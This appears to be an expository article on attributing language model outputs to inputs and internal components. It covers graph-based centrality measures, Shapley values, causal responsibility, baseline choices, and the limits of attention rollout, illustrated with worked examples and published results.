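# Measuring influence in layered networks to attribute model decisions

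## How a model's decision becomes a layered graph

In machine learning, attribution means scoring a model's inputs or internal units by how much each contributed to a chosen output. After a language model produces something harmful, an auditor may need these scores to identify which part of the prompt or which internal component was responsible. Many methods begin by treating the model as a graph, with its parts as nodes and the effects of earlier parts on later ones as weighted edges. A node's score then depends on the paths from it to the output. Network scientists have scored nodes since the 1950s, mostly in graphs of people, scientific journals and web pages, and they call their scoring rules centrality measures. Several of these measures have been proved to be the only ones with a particular list of properties. Whether such a proof still applies when an auditor uses the measure on a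 model depends largely on what the graph's nodes and edges represent.

### From tokens to a logit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) illustrates the problem of attribution with the phrase "the key to the cabinets". A correct continuation has a singular verb, so the logit of "is" should be higher than that of "are", and "key" should be the token that makes it higher. The plural noun "cabinets", which is nearer to the verb, has the opposite effect.

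Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the model starts by looking up the vector for the token at each position in the prompt. Every later step adds to these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at a position the residual stream. All communication between layers passes through the residual stream, which does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

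Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network of the older kind). Attention moves information between positions, and several attention heads do this side by side. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the vector that one head adds at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

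Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the attention weight $a_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The weights for a given $i$ are positive and sum to 1, and the condition $j \le i$ means that no position can read from later ones. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from the positions it reads. This matrix is fixed after training, but the head recomputes its attention weights for each prompt by comparing the vectors at the two positions. Where a head reads is therefore separate from what it copies. For example, a head might read mostly from "key" at the position of "cabinets" and copy the information that the noun is singular.

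The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, passes every number in the result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. This function complicates attribution because the effect of two inputs together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The problem is substantial because, according to Elhage and colleagues, MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

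After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get the logits. Since the vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for the original token vector, one for each head and one for each MLP layer. (A normalization step rescales the vector first, but the sum is exact if we treat the scale as a constant.) These terms are a kind of attribution, but they credit each component only with its direct contribution. If a head in layer 2 supplies information that an MLP in layer 20 uses to raise the logit for "is", the MLP gets all the credit for that increase.

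### Choosing nodes and edges

Tracing credit further back requires a graph of the intermediate steps. Information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If every edge in the graph follows that direction, the graph is layered and has no cycles. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) gives each token position two nodes per layer, one for the residual stream after attention and one for the stream after the MLP. Attention edges join different positions, an MLP edge joins the two nodes at one position, and residual edges carry each vector forward unchanged.

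*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) uses nodes of the same kind and gives every head its own edge for each pair of positions. For a 100-token prompt and a model of 32 layers with 32 heads each, the graph has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. The nodes are the 100 token vectors, two states per position in each of the first 31 layers, and two states in the last layer, where only the final position can still affect the prediction. More than 99 percent of the edges are attention edges.

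Other choices of node change which parts of the model an auditor can blame. Abnar and Zuidema keep one node per position and layer and average the attention weights over all heads, so their graph doesn't show individual heads. Elhage and colleagues use individual heads as the steps along a route, in small models without MLP layers. But Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that a whole head or MLP layer does many unrelated jobs, and that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They therefore train a second network to replace the MLP layers. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any one prompt and often easy to interpret. The active features become the nodes of what they call an attribution graph.

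The methods differ even more in how they assign weights to edges. An attention weight is easy to obtain, but it ignores the size of the vector it multiplies, so an edge can look important even when its vector is close to zero. Kervadec and colleagues measure the size of the vector each edge carries, as a share of everything arriving at the same node, so their weights are never negative. Ameisen and colleagues use linear effects, which can be positive or negative, and a negative weight means that one feature suppresses another.

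Linear effects of this kind exist only because of a simplification, which Elhage and colleagues explain as running the model twice. The first run records every head's attention weights, and the second uses them as fixed numbers. In a model without MLP layers, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, so credit can be passed along the edges by multiplication. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what moved between positions but not why the heads attended where they did.

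Freezing attention weights can hide half of a mechanism. In their two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found "induction heads", which continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. An induction head can locate that token only because a head in the first layer has added to each position some information about the token before it. The first-layer head changes where the induction head attends, and a graph with frozen attention weights omits this effect.

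### Paths, walks and matrix powers

A walk is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next, and a path is a walk that never visits the same node twice. The difference is large in a social network, where a rumour can pass back and forth between two friends indefinitely. In a layered graph, every walk is a path because every edge leads to a later layer.

An adjacency matrix stores a graph as a table with a row and a column for every node. The entry in a given row and column is the weight of the edge from the row's node to the column's node, or 0 if there is no edge. Suppose that a very small model has two input tokens, two internal units $h_1$ and $h_2$, and one output, the logit of "is", with these invented weights:

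| from / to | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | logit of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "cabinets" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The table omits the columns for the two tokens and the row for the logit, which contain only zeros. Two paths lead from "key" to the logit. The path through $h_1$ has weight 3 × 2 = 6 and the path through $h_2$ has weight 1 × (−1) = −1, so the total is 5. The only path from "cabinets" runs through $h_2$ and has weight −2.

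Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the same numbers. Matrix multiplication multiplies each entry in the row of "key" by the matching entry in the column of the logit and adds the products, which gives the same sum, 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1). In general, the $k$-th power of an adjacency matrix holds the total weight of all walks with $k$ edges, or the number of such walks if every edge has weight 1. The third power of this matrix is all zeros because no walk has three edges. If "key" also had a direct edge to the logit, as the residual stream provides in a real model, that edge would appear in the first power, and the path sum would be the sum of the first and second powers.

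A transformer with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs works the same way, except that the edges carry matrices. Leaving aside the movement between positions, Ferrando and colleagues expand it into

$$f(x) = xW_U + xW_1W_U + xW_2W_U + xW_1W_2W_U$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the copying matrices of the two heads. There is one term per path: straight down the residual stream, through the first head, through the second, and through both. Every further layer doubles the number of paths. A model with 32 such layers would have about 4.3 billion of them, and a few dozen matrix multiplications would still add them all up.

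A path can appear in the expansion but have little effect on the model's predictions. When Elhage and colleagues held the attention weights fixed and reran a two-layer model without the paths that pass through two heads, its predictions got only slightly worse.

The measures an auditor might apply to such a graph belong to four families. Path sums multiply the edge weights along each path and add up the products; attention rollout does this with attention weights. Flow measures treat each weight as the capacity of a pipe and compute how much could flow from a node to the output. Spreading measures start a random contagion at a node and calculate how much of the graph it should reach on average. Gradient measures use the rate at which the output changes when a node's value changes slightly.

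### What an axiom can prove about a scoring rule

These families can rank the same nodes differently, and axioms are a firmer basis than intuition for comparing them. An axiom is a property that a scoring rule can be proved to have or lack, such as giving a score of zero to any unit with no path to the output. One axiom is rarely enough to judge a rule. *Axioms for Centrality* (2013) considers the requirement that a new edge into a node should never lower that node's rank, and notes that a rule giving every node the same score would satisfy it.

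A characterization theorem proves that exactly one rule satisfies a given list of axioms on a stated class of problems. For example, a theorem in voting theory that covers only two-candidate elections proves that majority vote is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, never leaves a candidate worse off for gaining support, and lets one extra vote break a tie. The proof has to show that majority vote has these properties and that no other rule has all of them.

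*An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities* (Was and Skibski, 2021) proves theorems of this form for four centrality measures, including PageRank, best known from Google's search engine. Under two of the measures, a node passes its full importance along every outgoing edge, while under the other two, including PageRank, it divides its importance among them. Multiplying all of a node's outgoing weights by ten therefore changes nothing under PageRank, and the paper makes this one of its axioms. The axiom is reasonable for web links, but in a graph whose weights are contributions to a logit, it would discard the quantities that the auditor wants to know.

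The four theorems depend on the class of graphs as well as on the axioms. All four assume positive edge weights, so they don't apply to the example with "key" and "cabinets", where one edge has weight −1. Two of them also assume that the graph consists of pieces in which every node can reach every other. A layered graph doesn't meet this condition because no path leads from a later layer back to an earlier one.

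A theorem may characterize a different measure from the one it names. Altman and Tennenholtz presented axioms for PageRank, but *Axioms for Centrality* points out that they left out the damping factor, the constant by which PageRank discounts longer walks. Their axioms instead characterize Seeley's index, an older measure.

Even if a theorem applies to the graph, its axioms may not be the right ones. Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi (2016), in *Centrality Measures in Networks*, show that the standard centrality measures all satisfy the same three axioms (monotonicity, symmetry and additivity). The measures differ only in which facts about a node they use, such as how many neighbours it has, how many walks start from it, or how many shortest paths run through it. Two auditors who accept all three axioms could therefore still attribute the same decision to different nodes.

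### When an attribution is defensible

An attribution is defensible if the measure fits the auditor's question, its assumptions hold for the model, and its predictions hold when someone intervenes on the model. A uniqueness proof can help the auditor judge whether the measure fits the question, because it states the properties that define the measure, but mathematics doesn't determine which question to ask. In Bloch and colleagues' historical and economic examples, a measure that counts shortest paths through a node helps to explain the rise of the Medici, while a different one suits the spread of information. For a language model, "which words in the prompt raised this logit?" and "which component could we switch off to prevent it?" may also call for different measures.

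An auditor can check some assumptions, such as that all weights are positive, by inspecting the graph. Others are made earlier, when the model is converted into a graph. Abnar and Zuidema warn that their methods make many simplifying assumptions at that step and that users should interpret the scores with caution.

For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a substitute model that, with correction terms, reproduces the original model's output exactly. They stress that the two models may still reach that output by different mechanisms, so they test the graph with interventions. They change the strength of individual features inside the original model and compare the effects with those predicted from the graph. The effects mostly matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

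Kervadec and colleagues instead switch off every edge outside a chosen subgraph. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the edges was enough to recover the most likely next token. The model may not need those particular edges, however, because others may be able to produce the same result. Kervadec and colleagues therefore also remove the subgraph and measure how much the output degrades.

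## Fixing the question: which output, which units, compared with what

An auditor who wants to measure why a model wrote something must first choose which number to explain, which units can receive credit for it, and which comparison case to set against the actual run. Two auditors who choose differently can get different scores for the same prompt and model, even with the same measure.

### Which output

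A single logit is the simplest target, but its value means little alone because adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares it with several alternatives for experiments that copy internal activations from one run of a model into another. In the paper's main example, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the next token should be "Mary". A component that raises the logit of every name gets credit for "Mary", even if it does not favour Mary over John. Subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" removes this shared effect.

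Probabilities are easier to understand but distort the comparison between components. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so a component may look decisive only because others had already brought the token close to the top. When Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 appeared as a jump in probability. They trust the logit difference most, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends it, partly because it can reveal components that work against the correct answer. But the difference also grows when the wrong token's logit falls, so an intervention that merely damages the model can look like support for the right answer. It helps to check the two logits separately.

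A harmful output is usually longer than one token. The log-probability of a whole completion $y_1, \dots, y_T$ after a prompt $x$ is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This target covers the entire answer, including the many tokens that serve only grammar and style. Each term also depends on the tokens already written. Once a model has written "Sure, here are the steps", those words make the next ones likely, so a unit in the prompt gets credit at a later token only for what it adds beyond them.

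### Why this token and not another

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) extended contrastive explanations to language models, to explain why a model predicts a target token instead of a particular alternative, the foil. For many measures, a unit's contrastive score is its score for the target minus its score for the foil. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applied six attribution methods contrastively. For those that use the size of a gradient, it took the gradient of the difference between the two outputs and then measured its size, because sizes have no sign.

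Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried the contrastive approach on 926 real failures of small Qwen3 models. For each failure, four language models proposed candidates for the first token at which the answer went wrong, and human annotators checked them. The foil had to be a token that would put the answer back on a correct course if it replaced the wrong one. Its logit also had to be more than 1 below that of the wrong token, which means that the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the foil's probability.

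| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Average input tokens | Usable token pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | acting as an agent | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

Most failures had no usable pair. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds dropped out because no foil rescued the answer.

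For the remaining cases, Tan and colleagues passed the logit difference back through the layers with AttnLRP, a set of rules for dividing a score among the inputs of each operation. Input tokens with positive scores favour the wrong output token, and those with negative scores the foil. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but its score wasn't negative. Its score was negative in a larger model that preferred the foil, " and". Giving too little weight to relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

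On every benchmark except MATH, the token scores alone let the annotators make sense of most of the usable failures. Many MATH failures stayed unexplained even with a graph of the internal states. In one, the model was calculating a power and wrote 0 instead of 1 after "1.4". Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining this error would require tracing individual neurons. These classifications depend on judgement. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators agreed on only 47 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed on 88 percent of cases in a set from EvalPlus.

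A masking test gives firmer evidence. In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues hid the highest-scoring input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. They had to hide 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient, which failed in two cases. Any change in the top prediction counted as a success, so the test doesn't show that the answer became correct.

The choice of foil made a moderate difference. When Tan and colleagues tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.51 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same, so an auditor who lists ten important tokens can expect two or three to depend on the foil. Auditing harmful outputs poses a larger problem, because the method needs a single token where the answer goes wrong, and some harmful answers build up over many steps. Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting phrases or whole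 steps in such cases, but haven't yet tested this.

### Which units

The units can be tokens, sentences or documents in the prompt, or internal parts such as attention heads, neurons and features. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and then dividing the ones that matter.

Omitting even one token can hide the source of an error. Tan and colleagues leave the special token at the start of every input out of their token heatmaps because it often gets a disproportionately large score. But in one MATH failure, they used their internal graph to trace the wrong preference mainly to that token and hardly at all to the reasoning in the prompt. They interpret this as a built-in bias of the model.

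### Three audit questions and two scores

After fixing the target and the units, an auditor can still ask whether the output would have changed without a given unit, what share of the output is due to it, or which route its effect took through the model.

To answer the question about removal, we can take the unit out and see what happens. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units, and let $v(S)$ be the target's value when the units in $S$ have their actual values and all others have their values from the comparison case. The leave-one-out score of unit $i$ is

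$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, answers the question about shares. Starting from the comparison case, we switch the units to their actual values one at a time and record how much the target changes when we switch unit $i$. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

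The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a prompt contains two suspicious instructions, and the comparison prompt contains neither. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1 if the corresponding instruction is present and 0 if it is absent. In the OR case, either instruction is enough to produce the harmful output, so $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. In the AND case, the harmful output requires both, so $y = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$.

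With both instructions present, $y = 1$ in either case. Removing either instruction leaves $y$ at 1 in the OR case, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. In the AND case, removing either one lowers $y$ to 0, so both scores are 1. The Shapley value averages each instruction's contribution over the two orders in which the instructions can be added. In the OR case, the first instruction raises $y$ by 1 and the second adds nothing. In the AND case, the first adds nothing and the second raises $y$ by 1. Each instruction is first in one order and second in the other, so its average is 1/2 in both cases.

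| | OR case | AND case |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ with neither, one or both | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Leave-one-out scores add up to 0 in the OR case and 2 in the AND case, while the output changes by 1 in both, so they aren't shares of that change. Shapley values always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness. But here they are the same in both cases, even though preventing the output requires deleting only one instruction in the AND case and both in the OR case.

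With two units, a unit's Shapley value is the average of the effect of removing it from the actual case and the effect of adding it alone to the comparison case. Heimersheim and Nanda call the corresponding experiments on activations noising and denoising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary and finds both inputs of an AND, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient and finds both inputs of an OR. Averaging the two results loses this distinction, so it helps to report them separately.

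Shapley values also depend on how the auditor divides the prompt into units. If $x_2$ in the OR case is a paragraph of two sentences, either of which would be enough alone, then counting the sentences as separate units lowers the share of $x_1$ from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the model has not changed.

The exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of units, which is more than a million runs for 20 documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) defines Shapley values for the documents that a model retrieves before answering, and notes that computing them is feasible only for a small number of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids most of these runs by changing $v$. It splits the answer into key points, has a language model score how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from these scores. If two sources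 overlap, the more relevant one gets more credit. These values measure how well a source supports the answer, which may differ from how much the model used it.

Neither score shows which route the influence takes. Suppose head A affects a logit only through a later head B. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this circuit with one in which A acts on the logit directly while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching can't distinguish the two circuits, but path patching can because it lets a change in A reach only one chosen later component.

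### When either cause would have been enough

Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened, neither throw is a cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers miss causes in the same way when they remove one component at a time. Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several components often add up, in which case removing one component still reveals its effect.

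Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such gates in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. Removing one edge of an OR gate barely changed the output, while removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. The OR result follows partly from the definition, because Chen and colleagues define OR edges as those found by denoising but not by noising. A more informative result is that the edges entering an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of interchangeable parts.

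Redundancy is easier to establish in prompts because an auditor can read the copies. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents that state the same fact more than once, for example in a chart and again in the text. They tested four models on inputs with at least one such copy. When they masked the location that the benchmark lists as the source, 76 to 94 percent of the correct answers stayed correct. When they also masked every known copy, only 20 to 53 percent did. Each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers, but the gap was large in all four.

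Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite, which removes random parts of the input and fits a linear model to the effects. A listed source with copies scored about a third as much as one without, and all the copies together scored roughly as much as a single source. The Shapley value splits credit similarly in the OR case. Neither ContextCite nor masking one or all of the copies identifies which copy the model used.

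The theory of actual causation, which asks what caused a particular event, has a different solution. Under a definition by Halpern and Pearl, an event can be a cause if the effect would depend on it after some change elsewhere. Suzy's throw qualifies because the bottle would have depended on it if Billy hadn't thrown. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a degree of responsibility,

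$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that make the effect depend on the cause. If someone wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each winning vote has degree 1.

In the OR case, $x_1$ becomes decisive once the auditor removes $x_2$, and vice versa, so each instruction has degree 1/2. In the AND case, both are already decisive and have degree 1. The degree of responsibility separates the two cases without dropping to 0 when a cause has a substitute. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), it also matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. It isn't a moral verdict, since it ignores intentions and available alternatives.

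*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that this measure considers only the smallest set of changes. Suppose one instruction is enough alone and two others are enough only as a pair. All three have degree 1/2, because one other change can make any of them decisive. The instruction that works alone has a Shapley value of 2/3, and each of the others has 1/6.

The answer can also depend on which variables the causal model includes. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first. In a model that represents only the two throws and the shattering, both throws are causes. Chockler and Halpern add variables for which rock hits the bottle, and then only Suzy's throw is a cause. Language models contain backups similar to the second throw. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that take over a task when a researcher disables the heads that normally do it. In one study, the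 backup restored about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the original component looked much less important than it was.

### Compared with what

An attribution can give credit only for differences between the actual case and the comparison case. So far, the comparison case has contained neither instruction. If it contains $x_2$ but not $x_1$, then for AND, $x_1$ gets all the credit and $x_2$ gets none, though the output needs both. For OR, the output is already 1 without $x_1$, so there is no difference to attribute.

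Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark and recall facts about it. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt shows where the model represents the language, but can miss the recall components because both versions may use them. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" picks out the components that determine which fact the model recalls. In an audit, comparing a harmful request with a harmless one would answer a different question from comparing the harmful request with and without a phrase meant to get around the model's safeguards.

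Some measures replace the prompt's token vectors with neutral ones instead of using a second prompt. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline input for which the model's output is close to zero. For text it suggests vectors of zeros, though it notes that they don't correspond to any valid input. Other candidates are the padding token, which fills unused space, and the mask token, which some models are trained to treat as a missing word.

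The choice of baseline can change the total that the scores must add up to. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that, for inputs of 100 tokens, a model's output was 0.07 when every token was a mask token and 1.12 when every token was padding. If the output for the actual text were 3, the scores in a complete attribution would add up to 2.93 with the mask baseline and 1.88 with the padding baseline.

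The choice of baseline doesn't always make a large difference. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared zero, mask, padding and average vectors as baselines by removing the tokens that scored highest. All four performed very similarly in one test, but in another the mask was best, zeros were slightly worse, and the padding and average vectors came last.

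Models that generate text from left to right usually have no trained mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models were never trained to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information, so their output may be arbitrary when either is used as the baseline. An auditor can use a real prompt as the baseline instead, but then has to justify every word that differs from the original.

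## Attention rollout and its edge weights

Attention rollout needs no baseline input, because it uses only the attention weights from a single run of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists it as one of the two main methods that use the internal structure of a transformer language model. Rollout is easy to compute. Its scores look like shares of responsibility, but whether they are depends on what the attention weights represent.

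### The algorithm and its assumptions

Abnar and Zuidema first average the attention weights of all the heads in a layer. In the resulting matrix $W$, row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to every position, so each row sums to 1. The identity matrix $I$, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, represents the residual stream. Adding the two matrices and halving the result keeps the row sums at 1:

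$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

The rollout of a model with $L$ layers is the product of these matrices:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the path sum from token $j$ to position $i$ in the last layer. An auditor reads the row for the position where the model makes its prediction. The scores in that row are never negative and sum to 1.

The rollout weights would be true shares of the final vector if each layer only averaged vectors in the proportions given by $A$. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) lists what the calculation leaves out: the matrices that determine what a head copies, the MLPs and the normalization steps. The weight of one half is also a convention. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) notes that it isn't literally correct for the image model DINOv2, which multiplies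 the output of each attention part and MLP by learned numbers before adding it to the residual stream.

Averaging over heads loses information too. Suppose one head reads only from "key" and copies the fact that it is singular, while another reads only from "cabinets" and copies nothing that affects the verb. The average gives each noun half the attention.

Since no weight is negative, a token that lowers a logit can look the same as one that raises it. For example, Abnar and Zuidema's model chose the correct verb form for a sentence that began "the article on" and continued with a proper noun and "large systems". Rollout gave relatively high scores both to "article", the subject, and to "systems", a plural noun that should have favoured the wrong form.

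The calculation also does not use the output. After "the key to the cabinets", rollout gives the same scores whether the auditor asks about "is" or "are", so a contrastive score would be zero for every token.

### The first test and later comparisons

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small encoder with 6 layers and 8 heads to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. Every position in an encoder can attend to every other, and this one made its prediction from a special token called CLS. To find out which words mattered, they replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. On 2,000 test sentences, the rank correlation between these effects and rollout in the final layer averaged 0.71, compared with 0.29 for that layer's raw attention weights.

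Combining layers helped less than this suggests, because raw attention in the first layer already had a correlation of 0.69. The final-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for raw attention. For DistilBERT, a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the same correlations were only about 0.13 and 0.09 on 100 sentences.

Later comparisons usually mask the highest-scoring tokens and record how far the model's confidence falls. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) did this for 14 methods on five text classification datasets, masking between 10 and 90 percent of the tokens. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the predicted class for four of the methods, where a larger fall is better. The methods in the last two columns replace the path sum with a maximum flow.

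| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow, attention weights | Flow, attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 |
| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 |

Rollout scored lowest of the 14 methods on every dataset except IMDB. On those four datasets, the auditor would have done better with raw attention.

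Results for images are similar. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared four methods by removing patches of an image, and rollout came last on all three datasets. *GLIMPSE* (2025) tested models that take both images and text, and rollout did worse than raw attention both when the most important patches were removed and when only those patches were kept.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a better result for rollout. Removing the pixels that rollout ranked highest lowered a small image transformer's confidence much faster than removing the pixels that other explanation methods ranked highest lowered the confidence of other kinds of network. But this comparison changes both the network and the method, so rollout may not explain the whole difference. Further tests on the transformer suggest that combining the layers accounts for part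 of it.

### How the first token takes over

The rule that no position can read from later ones is called a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that the mask would bias rollout toward the start of the input. An example with three tokens shows how strong this bias can be. In every layer, let each position spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac34&0\\ \tfrac16&\tfrac16&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}$$

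With one layer, the rollout from the third token is the last row of $A$, (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). For a second layer, we multiply this row by $A$. The first token's score becomes 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 23/72, and the whole row is (23/72, 17/72, 32/72). After $n$ layers, the third token has a score of $(2/3)^n$, the second has $2\left[(3/4)^n-(2/3)^n\right]$, and the first has the rest.

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
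|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Each token's attention is spread evenly over the tokens it can attend to, and the scores would be the same for any three-token prompt. They result from the first row of $A$. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there, which makes it an absorbing state in random-walk terms. Each step back from the output through the layers moves part of the other tokens' shares to earlier positions, and no step moves any share to a later one.

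Multiplying many matrices whose rows sum to 1 can make the rows of the product alike, even without a causal mask. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two least similar rows. It is 1 if two rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. In the three-token example, it falls from 0.83 after one layer to 0.06 after twelve. Biccari and colleagues show that when the coefficient is small, every row of the rollout is close to the same list of scores, so an auditor who asks about two different positions gets nearly the same answer.

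In their own models, which predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. Rollout's full ranking of the measurements agreed only weakly with a ranking by approximate Shapley values.

Attention rollout can erase the difference between two tokens' attention weights in a single layer. Rola gives the example of two tokens that attend only to each other. Their attention weights don't overlap, but adding the identity matrix and halving the result gives both tokens the row (1/2, 1/2).

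*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in causal models, the cumulative attention from every position converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text's content. The theorem covers attention layers without a residual stream and assumes that the weight matrices stay within fixed bounds. Softmax never makes an attention weight exactly zero, so in every layer each position sends at least a little of its share back to the start. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but does not prevent it.

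*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the speed of this process for uniform attention in a long prompt, again without a residual stream. If $x$ is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length, the density of influence after $H$ layers is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

By this formula, the first tenth of the prompt receives 10 percent of the influence after one layer, 33 percent after two and 80 percent after four.

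Positional encodings, which represent token order, can instead shift attention toward nearby tokens. One kind lowers the attention score by a fixed amount $m$ for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that cumulative attention then peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back after $t$ layers. With $m = 1$, the peak is about 7 tokens back after 12 layers and 19 after 32, so adding layers still moves it toward the start.

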